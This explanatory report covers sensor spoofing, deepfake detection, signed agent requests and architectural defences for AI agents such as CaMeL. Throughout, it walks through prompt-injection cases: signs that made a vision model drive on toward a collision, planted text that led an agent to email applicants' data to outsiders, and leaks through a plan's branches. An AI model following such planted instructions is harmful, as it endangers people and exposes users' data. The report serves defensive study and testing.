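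GPS spoofing has by far the most evidence from outside the laboratory of any sensor attack, though mainly from ships and aircraft. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026. Some ships appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. In April, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) estimated that interference affected 900 flights a day, some of which received false warnings to pull up. Both figures include jamming as well as spoofing, and the militaries responsible were mostly trying to stop drones. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (RNTF, 2026) covers a Georgia Tech study of where ships encounter spoofing.

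Europe's Galileo satellites now offer a partial remedy for spoofing. They digitally sign their navigation messages, and a receiver can use a public key to check that a message came from Galileo, as EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* explains. The service is free and became operational on 24 July 2025. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*, many receivers need only a software update to use it.

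According to Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, the signature covers the message's contents, such as the satellites' orbits and clocks. It doesn't cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver also needs. An attacker could therefore still shift the position the receiver calculates by rebroadcasting real signals with a delay, although the signature makes the signals less predictable and the attack harder. Similar protection for ordinary GPS messages is planned only for after 2027. The European GNSS Service Centre reports in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that receiver makers are building the Galileo check into commercial products, but Jiménez and colleagues describe its use in vehicle communications as at a very early stage.

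A car can also compare its satellite position with readings from its own motion sensors. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) takes the largest disagreement seen in normal driving as the limit and treats anything larger as suspicious. An attacker can stay under such a limit by changing the position slowly. If a car tolerated a speed difference of half a metre per second and checked nothing else, an attacker could move its reported position by 30 metres in a minute.

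### False laser returns

Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker can fire stronger pulses at the sensor to make it detect nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Earlier researchers had managed this only at short range against stationary or very slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar with an infrared camera and can aim lasers at it from 110 metres away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*).

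On a private road, researchers tried to hide a pedestrian from two commercial lidars, each mounted on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
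| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so the result for the Livox Horizon is alarming. The AT128 can recognise its own pulses, probably by the interval between them, so the researchers needed a more elaborate attack. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian half the time with or without that attack, so there is no sign that the attack had any effect at that distance.

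In a separate test, the attack hid an inflatable car from a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, and the vehicle crashed into it at low speed. The vehicle also stopped for a wall that didn't exist. The team didn't test commercial robotaxis, which may have their own countermeasures. It warned companies that use lidar before publishing, and it recommends newer lidars, an alarm for the unusual noise the attack creates, and slowing down when that alarm goes off.

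A mirror could still fool a lidar that recognises its own pulses, because the mirror sends back genuine pulses from the wrong direction. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors, with no electronics, can add objects to Autoware's view or remove them.

Some vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, used false laser returns to shift the position calculated from lidar, then detected the attack by comparing that position with readings from inertial sensors. These sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and turning, which a laser at the roadside can't change.

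False data can also come from another car. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes simulated cars that shared lidar data. An attacker's altered data made the victim brake for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads, cutting its speed by 52% on average. The paper's own defence caught the attack in all 22 runs, but every run contained an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the defence would raise a false alarm.

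### Text in front of a robot's camera

Some experimental robots use a model that reads both images and text to decide what to do, so a printed sign can act as a prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so the one behind should have stopped, and put up a sign telling it to proceed. They had first searched for the words and colours that worked best on each model.

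| Model | Wrongly chose to proceed, no sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o mentioned that the vehicle could crash, then recommended going forward because the sign suggested it was safe. In a simulation, a sign labelling a cluttered roof as safe to land on diverted a drone there in 92% of runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the team tested no commercial car, so these rates don't apply to vehicles on the road.

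Burbano and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a public street can't accept instructions only from approved sources, because a road worker may hold up a handwritten sign that it has to obey. A car that ignored all text would miss that sign too. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, then stopped work because of some words on a nearby artwork. The paper's defence, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are very little evidence. An emergency brake that responds to measured distance and takes no instructions from the language model is a more dependable safeguard, at least against collisions.

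### Cloned voices and faces

An automated voice or face check typically turns a recording into a list of numbers and compares it with numbers stored when the customer enrolled. A clone made from the customer's public videos can produce nearly the same numbers. The system therefore needs a separate test for whether the recording is synthetic, and such tests do much worse outside the laboratory.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that people had circulated in 2024, along with genuine material, from 88 websites in 52 languages. It scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. A drop of that size brings even a detector that was nearly perfect on the older tests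 close to guessing.

Commercial deepfake detectors were more accurate than open-source ones but less accurate than human forensic analysts. None reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which also reports that simple changes in quality defeat most open-source detectors. This is a problem for phone and video calls, where the connection often degrades quality. The best commercial image detector scored 82%, compared with 61% to 69% for three open-source models. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of the open-source methods to 81% just by choosing better training settings.

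Buyers should be wary of advertised accuracy figures. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that commercial products' measured accuracy was markedly lower than advertised, and *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found large differences in how well commercial tools performed on real political deepfakes.

None of these tests measured identity checks directly. A bank can ask the caller to repeat a random phrase, which a detector of social media fakes can't do. But a fraudster can practise on the same kind of detector before calling. The fakes are from 2024, and both the cloning tools and the detectors have changed since.

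### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank takes a million calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector catches 99% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. It would catch 99 fakes and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine callers.

There are 100 fake calls, and the detector catches 99. There are 999,900 genuine calls, and it flags 9,999 of those. The probability that a flagged call is fake is therefore:

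99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about one alarm in 100 is correct. If the detector classified 82% of both fake and genuine calls correctly, about one alarm in 2,200 would be correct.

A second check can help in two ways, depending on how the bank combines the results. The figures in the table apply if the second check has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's.

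| Rule for raising an alarm | Fakes missed out of 100 | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector flags the call | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Both checks flag it | 2 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Either check flags it | 0.01 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

If the bank acts only when both checks flag a call, it avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses one more fake. If it acts when either check flags a call, it catches almost every fake but bothers twice as many honest customers. The bank might act on either flag before moving a large sum and require both for routine calls.

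The gain depends on the checks being independent. Two voice detectors trained on similar data may both make errors on a bad phone line. If the second repeated half of the first's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

Calling the customer back on the number already on file is a better second check, because line quality has little to do with who controls a phone. It fails if the thief has taken over the number. At three minutes each, calling back all 10,098 flagged customers would also take about 505 hours.

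The bank could reduce the share of false alarms by running the detector only where fraud is more common. If one in 100 requests to change payment details came from a clone, half of the alarms on those requests would be correct with only one detector.

### Agents that sign their requests

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the User-Agent, a line in each request that names the software. Anyone can copy that line, so an agent can pose as a person's browser or as another company's agent. Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself. Sites can also check a visitor's network address against a list of known ones. Addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them to many customers, so a site may not know who is using one.

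Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signatures instead. Their proposal, still a draft in September 2026, works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software uses the private key to sign the name of the website it is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature was made and expires.
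3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
4. If they are valid, the website applies its own rules for that operator, such as a limit on requests per minute.

The website must check that the key belongs to the address named in the request. If the site looks up keys without their addresses, an impostor could get it to save the impostor's own key, then send a request that names a well-known company's address but is signed with that key. The site would accept the request as the company's.

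*web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI already signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel can check these signatures.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that somebody holding the private key that matches the published one signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A dishonest operator can also publish a key, and can move to a new address after a site blocks the old one. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose a public "card" on which an operator lists its agent's identity and purpose. The operator writes the card, so the site still has to decide whether to trust it.

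If the signature covers only the website's name, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which still gives an attacker time to do a lot of damage. Agents can reduce the danger by using shorter expiry times and by also signing the page address and the contents of the request. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but a website may keep accepting it until the site's saved copy of the list expires.

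A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person or an agent, since most requests from both are unsigned. Signatures therefore help a site recognize honest agents, but not catch an agent posing as a person.

A website also needs to check whether the user authorised the agent. The agent can prove this by sending an OAuth access token with each request, but as the Drift theft showed, anyone who copies a token can use it. If the site ties each token to one operator and requires that operator's signature, a thief also needs the operator's private key.

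Agents also have to check the services they connect to. An encrypted connection lets the agent's software confirm that a connector controls the web address it claims, but an impostor can register a similar-looking address and pass the same test. The firm with the office assistant should therefore keep a list of exact connector addresses on its server that the model can't add to. For connectors that run on the firm's own computers, the server can compare fingerprints. These checks only identify the connector and can't show that its operator is honest about what happens behind it, as in Anthropic's account of Moonshot passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

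These checks also can't show that an agent is still working for its owner. Suppose a customer's purchasing agent reads a web page with planted instructions and then asks the firm to send the next order to a new address. The signature and token are valid, and the request does come from the customer's agent. The firm can limit the damage by letting verified agents repeat orders to known addresses and having an employee confirm any new address with the customer. If a hijacked request still gets through, the firm can at least use the signature to identify whose agent to investigate.

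## Building security in from the start: the argument, the evidence and the cost

The firm with the office assistant has made all its changes after installing the product. A stranger's email still enters the same prompt as the client records, because the vendor built the assistant that way and the firm can't rebuild it.

Supporters of security by design think the vendor should have dealt with this before it had a product to sell. Their argument has three premises:

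1. Some weaknesses lie in a system's architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together, and not in any faulty line of code.
2. A later patch can close one route that such a weakness opens, but the weakness remains and so do other routes.
3. A defender has to close every route, while an attacker needs only one.

If these are true, the maker needs a different architecture, and changing it should be easiest before anyone depends on the old one. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary bugs, such as the gap in Microsoft's link filter that helped EchoLeak. The claim that early changes are easier needs separate evidence because it is about cost.

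### Penetrate and patch

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on whether this could be done safely. The panel found that designers had prepared for users who made mistakes but not for users who attacked the system. It saw little chance of securing a system later if its designers had not built security in from the start.

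The panel had seen what repairs could achieve. After a team of testers broke into one large system, its owner and manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes. A second attempt to break in then succeeded with less than a week of one person's work. The panel estimated the costs of four approaches, in dollars of the time:

| Approach | Cost to the defender | Cost of breaking in |
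| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the system alone | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild parts of it | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild all of it | $10 million | Blocked |

On these figures, a defender who repaired the known flaws paid $500,000 to add $5,000 to the attacker's costs. But the figures come from a panel that was asking the Air Force to fund a redesign. Most of them are guesses, and nobody had yet built the system in the last row.

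Seven years later, Roger Schell, the officer who managed the study, described a "penetrate and patch treadmill" in *Computer Security* (1979). His team had broken into Multics, which had the best security design it had seen. Honeywell, the manufacturer, corrected every flaw the team reported, but the team got in again through a new flaw that the corrections had created. Schell thought this would probably keep happening, because the flaws came from people struggling with a hard design problem, and the same people wrote the fixes. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) likewise describes the search for flaws as unending in most cases.

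The attacker has the advantage because one open flaw can be enough. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and its maker finds and correctly fixes 900. If an attacker independently finds ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one is still open is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the maker found 90 times as many.

Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data or another program. It must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyse completely. The Air Force's existing operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to analyse completely. If a small monitor works, flaws in the rest of the software won't expose data to unauthorised people.

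### Three old principles and the office assistant

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One is least privilege, which the firm has already applied. The others are to keep the design simple, refuse access by default, check every access, avoid relying on a secret design, require two keys where feasible, share few mechanisms between users, and make protections easy to use. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

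Refusing access by default is called "fail-safe defaults". *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares it to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. If the firm wrongly leaves a folder off a list of permitted folders, an employee will soon complain, but a folder wrongly left off a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until a thief finds it. The assistant should therefore start with no access to folders, connectors or web addresses, and the firm should add each one for a stated reason. The reason matters because an approved address can still let data out, as happened in EchoLeak.

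Checking every access is hard. The assistant's server checks each tool call, but the chat window can load an image without going through the server. A better design would send all outgoing requests through one piece of software, including those that an answer triggers when it appears on screen. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against relying on the saved result of an earlier check. If the assistant gets a file key that lasts an hour at 9:50 and the employee leaves the client's team at 10:00, the key will still open that client's folder at 10:45. The file service can prevent this by checking the team list at every request.

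The two-key principle would limit the damage if an intruder took over the server that requests everyone's keys, a problem the firm's earlier cuts left unsolved. The firm could put the software that issues keys on a separate machine, under a different administrator, and have it issue an employee's key only when that employee's own login confirms the request. An intruder on the assistant's server could then misuse only the accounts of employees who were working at the time.

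### CaMeL: planning before reading

Language models fit the first premise unusually well, because they have no boundary between instructions and data for a patch to repair. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of model. They propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action.

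The best-known attempt to build such an agent is CaMeL, published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It develops Simon Willison's 2023 suggestion that one model should plan and act while another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Priya.

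1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier's latest email, extracts the date and sends the date to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text as a variable, a named value that the program can use. The planning model never sees the text.
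3. The program gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model and asks for the date. This model has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer as another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a tag on each value that records where it came from and who may read it. The date gets its tag from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security rule, also written as ordinary code. The rule uses the tool's name, the values going into it and their tags to allow or refuse the call.

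If the email contains an instruction to forward the client records to a stranger, the quarantined model's output may follow it. But the model can only return text, and the program has no step that forwards records. At most, the attacker can make the assistant send Priya a wrong date.

The rules are needed when a step in the plan is risky. If the employee asks the assistant to send meeting notes to the address given in an email, an attacker who wrote the email can supply their own address. The plan is what the employee wanted, so setting it in advance doesn't help. The tags show that the address came from an outsider and that only staff may read the notes, so a rule can block the call.

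CaMeL's interpreter does much the same job as Anderson's reference monitor. It runs outside the model and checks every tool call, and people can inspect its code, which they can't usefully do with the model's billions of weights.

### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL gave much stronger protection than an agent with no defence and completed modestly fewer tasks, 77% compared with 84%.

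Other tests have had worse results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, in a rerun with security rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. The paper also reports that another design, Randori, achieved nearly perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. The loss of usefulness may therefore come from CaMeL's particular design and rules, not from the whole approach.

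In one of the failures in that rerun, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that took each instruction from the file and ran the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent. Separating planning from reading cannot protect a user who asks the agent to follow instructions in a stranger's document.

Two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. One was a similar case, in which a document directed a payment, and Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded such cases from what CaMeL was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the planted text in the quotation as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* found much the same remaining cases in four independent systems, which suggests that they reflect a limit of the approach.

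Data can also leak through the choices in a plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan whose next step depends on the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the plan emails a supplier only if the answer is "yes", and the quarantined model has read both the supplier's message and some confidential notes. The supplier could plant text that makes the model answer "yes" only when the notes mention a rival bid. The email may contain nothing secret, but its arrival reveals the answer. Tags that follow only the data miss this leak because the secret affects whether the email is sent, not what it contains. Each run reveals very little, but an attacker may get many runs.

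CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three agents each ran CaMeL. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications on Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, one of which contained planted instructions, and the main agent correctly treated the applications as untrusted. It then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

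Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. Across their benchmark's attack tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new method. The new method reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models. They ran these tests without any security rules, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. In the rerun, however, almost all attacks in one category succeeded when there were no rules, so a single success rate for CaMeL is of little use unless the reader also knows which kinds of attack it covers.

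Nikolaou and colleagues address a different shortcoming of CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can do a lot of work before a rule stops it. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network and the plan has no approval step, CaMeL will detect this only at the end. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running it. If some path breaks a rule, it sends that path to the planning model so that the model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

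A defence can also look safer than it is because the agent has stopped working, since an agent that does nothing resists every attack. *CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on small models and reports such a fault in DRIFT, another defence. DRIFT's original software removed the first and last characters of each tool request, assuming they were brackets. Small models often left the brackets out, so the agent ran no tools. Tests should therefore always report completed tasks alongside blocked attacks.

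### Simpler designs and what they give up

CaMeL is one of several ways to apply the same idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, most of them easier to build.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What planted text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Any request the designer didn't foresee | Nothing, if it is in the results |
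| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Changing course after reading something | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that need a free-form answer from each document | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
| Two models | A model without tools reads; the planner handles its answers only by name | Planning that depends on what the text says | Change the answer that the reader returns |
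| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can write out in advance | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model writes the reply | Replies that depend on the exact wording | Influence the first step |

The last pattern protects against text in the user's own request. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search, then remove the question, including any demand for a huge discount, from the prompt before presenting the offers.

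For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a fixed plan would seldom make it less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on a stranger's text. For "Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", the agent must first find out who the collaborators are, so it needs a flexible plan, but no email has to change that plan. "Reply with the information the sender wants" is riskier. The agent has to learn from the stranger's email what to look for, and planted text could make it look for something sensitive and hide the result in the reply in invisible characters.

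A short list of permitted tools can also be less safe than it looks. An agent that can only find files and move them could still find the payroll file and move it to a public folder. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers combine a fixed plan with other controls.

The office firm can't add most of these patterns itself, but it can split the work between two assistants. One could sort incoming mail into fixed categories without seeing client files, and the other could work on client files without seeing new mail. An employee who wanted a reply based on both would have to copy the relevant facts across. That is tiresome, but the firm can estimate the extra work before it buys.

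### Does fixing things early save money?

A common argument for security by design is that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix late than early. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, many tests and pages of documentation.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm and to related work. Boehm used data from large projects of the 1970s, but the data points are not available for others to check. Later sources were often worse. One widely used comparison listed nine sets of figures as if they came from studies, but only one was based on real data from multiple projects, and four were invented examples.

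The team then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time by the minute. It compared how long errors of the same origin took to fix at different stages. Errors in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix in the first review, 33 minutes when developers combined their code for testing, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Design errors took 11 minutes in the first review and 14 in the final tests with users. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest increase was in the time taken to fix errors made in planning, which tripled.

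This is good evidence against a general hundredfold rule, but weaker evidence about security. The data stop before delivery, so they leave out the cost of getting customers to install a fix and of any break-in. Most projects were small, with a median team of six. All used the same management method, which encourages early reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. A quarter of the fixes concerned documentation. The study didn't separate out architectural weaknesses, which are the subject of the argument for security by design.

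Some older evidence does suggest that late fixes cost more in large projects. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported, without publishing the data, that errors found after delivery cost more than 100 times as much to fix as those found early. In a million-line missile defence system, by contrast, changes to the design took only about twice the effort of changes to the code. Its developers had worked to remove architectural risks early, so this doesn't show how much effort a late redesign would have taken.

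Makers who want to justify early security work should therefore avoid the hundredfold figure. They could instead estimate the cost of rebuilding their own product to add security later. Adding CaMeL, for example, would mean replacing the part that decides which tool to call next.

### What Android gained from a safer language

Google's experience with Android, its operating system for phones, is stronger evidence because it shows what happened to security flaws after a design change. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Attackers can use such mistakes to steal data or run their own code. Rust, a newer language, rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust but did not rewrite all the old ones.

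According to The Hacker News (2025), the number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google that these flaws made up less than 20% of all Android's security flaws for the first time in 2025. He found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

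The Rust figure depends on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, and there may be others that nobody has found. Even with nine more, the rate would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem is that the two bodies of code differ. People have searched the C and C++ code for longer, and developers may have chosen Rust for parts that suited it. About 4% of the Rust code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language otherwise forbids.

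Google also found that safer code didn't slow its developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes. For medium and large changes, developers withdrew Rust code about a quarter as often as C++ code. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, and the comparison is fairer because many of them use both languages. But this is one company's account of its own decision, and it leaves out the cost of training people and building the tools.

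The Android case supports the idea that removing a whole class of flaws works better than finding them one at a time. It also shows that a maker doesn't have to do this from the start. Android was more than a decade old when Google introduced Rust, and the gains came from changing how Google wrote new code.

It's less clear how far the lesson carries over to AI. Rust works because its designers could state exactly what counts as a memory mistake, and a program can check for it. Nobody can state exactly which sentences in an email count as instructions. Designs such as CaMeL avoid that question by controlling what any text from the email can affect, whether or not it is an instruction.

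### The case for fixing problems later

Designers can't plan for attacks that nobody has thought of. Someone who designed an assistant in 2021, before prompt injection had a name, would probably have protected its passwords and servers but missed the problem that now matters most. A company that spends a year on known threats may also find that its product has changed by then. This is a good reason to keep a design simple and easy to change, but it doesn't justify ignoring well-known weaknesses, which now include prompt injection.

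Security that makes a product much less useful can also fail. If the safe assistant can't reply to a client, some employees will paste the client's file into a public chatbot that the firm doesn't control. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles partly because people have to apply the protections routinely.

Delay also costs money. Suppose a redesign would hold up a product for three months and cost its maker $3 million in lost sales, while a serious breach would cost $100 million in all. The redesign is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a breach by more than 3 percentage points. A reduction that large seems likely for an assistant that reads strangers' mail and client records together, but not for one that only searches a staff handbook.

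Models have also become harder to trick. Even without a defence, 87% of the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested failed, and Anthropic's browser assistant did better still. If models keep improving, the extra protection from a redesign may not justify the lost usefulness for low-stakes work. But a benchmark average doesn't show how a model will do against an attack designed specifically for it. A firm that would suffer badly from a single successful attack has more reason to want a limit that doesn't depend on the model.

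Perhaps the best argument for waiting is that patching has become cheap. AI tools can now find flaws, write fixes and test them at a fraction of the old cost, so a few people might finish Anderson's 10 to 15 person-years of repairs in weeks. This weakens the second premise for ordinary bugs, because a maker who can fix nearly all of them quickly leaves attackers few routes in. It doesn't weaken the premise for prompt injection, which has no known patch. The same tools also help attackers find flaws the maker missed, and they make it cheaper to rebuild a system on a better design.

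A sensible compromise is to settle the decisions that are hardest to reverse early in the design. For an AI assistant, these include whether the same model both reads text from strangers and chooses which tools to use, which software checks each action, and whether that software can trace where a piece of data came from. Developers can change filters, warning messages and lists of approved addresses every week.

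### Why makers spend too little

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 study), argued in 2001 that bad incentives explain insecure systems at least as well as bad technology does. People protect a system poorly when someone else bears the losses from its failures. His best-known example was the cash machine. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, so they had less reason to be careful, and they suffered a wave of fraud.

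In the example of the delayed product, suppose customers would bear $90 million of the $100 million loss. Avoiding a breach would then save the maker only $10 million, so the $3 million redesign would have to lower the chance of a breach by more than 30 percentage points for the maker to gain from it. The redesign could be well worth its cost to the maker and customers combined and still be a bad investment for the maker, which has to pay for it. The Drift theft was similar, since Salesloft lost the tokens but its customers lost the data.

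Anderson also pointed out that software markets often reward the first company to enter, because customers attract more customers and find it hard to leave. A maker may therefore do best by releasing early and adding security once it has won the market. Buyers can't easily punish this, because they can't see a product's architecture. If a secure assistant and an insecure one look the same in a demonstration, the cheaper one will usually sell better, and the maker of the secure one can't recover what it spent on security.

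Schell had noticed something similar inside the Air Force, where offices could approve a computer's security controls without being responsible for any break-in that followed. The Air Force also ended its own programme for a secure operating system after $8 million of work, with about $10 million still to do. Schell complained that officials had wanted examples of enemy agents caught in the act, which were practically impossible to get.

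He was also suspicious of a rule that made people review large amounts of computer output for secrets before releasing it. The reviewers were unlikely to spot any, so he thought the rule's purpose might be to shift liability from designers to users. The same suspicion is reasonable when an AI agent asks its user to approve dozens of actions a day. A confirmation before a large payment is useful, but a maker whose agent asks about everything may mostly be collecting evidence that the user agreed.

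### What governments advise

Official guidance is meant to correct this, partly by showing buyers what to expect. The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 voluntary principles. Under these, developers should design for security as well as performance, assess threats to their systems, keep track of their models, data and prompts, check their suppliers, test before release and keep providing updates. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised organisations to record where their AI data came from and use digital signatures to detect changes to it.

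The UK National Cyber Security Centre still gives the most specific advice for agents, which is that designers should plan for some injections to succeed. CaMeL follows much the same principle, though the centre doesn't require any particular design.

Such advice leaves much to the maker's judgement, and a company can follow every heading of a code and still give one model too much power. Binding duties, which a later section covers, can change the incentives more directly. Until they do, a buyer can ask for details that a demonstration won't reveal. The office firm could ask its vendor to show, step by step, what happens when a stranger's email contains an instruction to send out a client's file, and which piece of software would block it. If the vendor can only answer that the model has learned not to do it, the firm should use separate assistants for client files and strangers' email.

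## Testing the defences, and the legal risk of testing

Somebody has to attack a system to find out whether its defences work. A vendor who can name the software that would block a planted instruction has only described the design.

### Setting up a test

The tester first defines the harm precisely enough for ordinary software to detect it. For the office assistant, one harm is text from a client file reaching an address outside the firm. The tester can fill a copy of the client folders with invented records, put a unique string of characters in each record, and have software search every outgoing request and saved draft for those strings. This search could miss a record sent in coded form, so the software should also log every address that the assistant or the chat window contacts.

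Many testers instead ask a second model to judge whether an attack worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers can fool such judges too, and checked their own successes by hand.

Next, the tester decides what the attacker knows and how many times the attacker may try. Some attackers have the model's weights, some see only its answers, and a stranger who emails the office assistant may see nothing. It is still sensible to assume the attacker knows how the defences work, because a design rarely stays secret. The test should allow as many tries as a real attacker could make. An outsider can send the firm hundreds of emails, so a test with one try per task would be too easy to pass.

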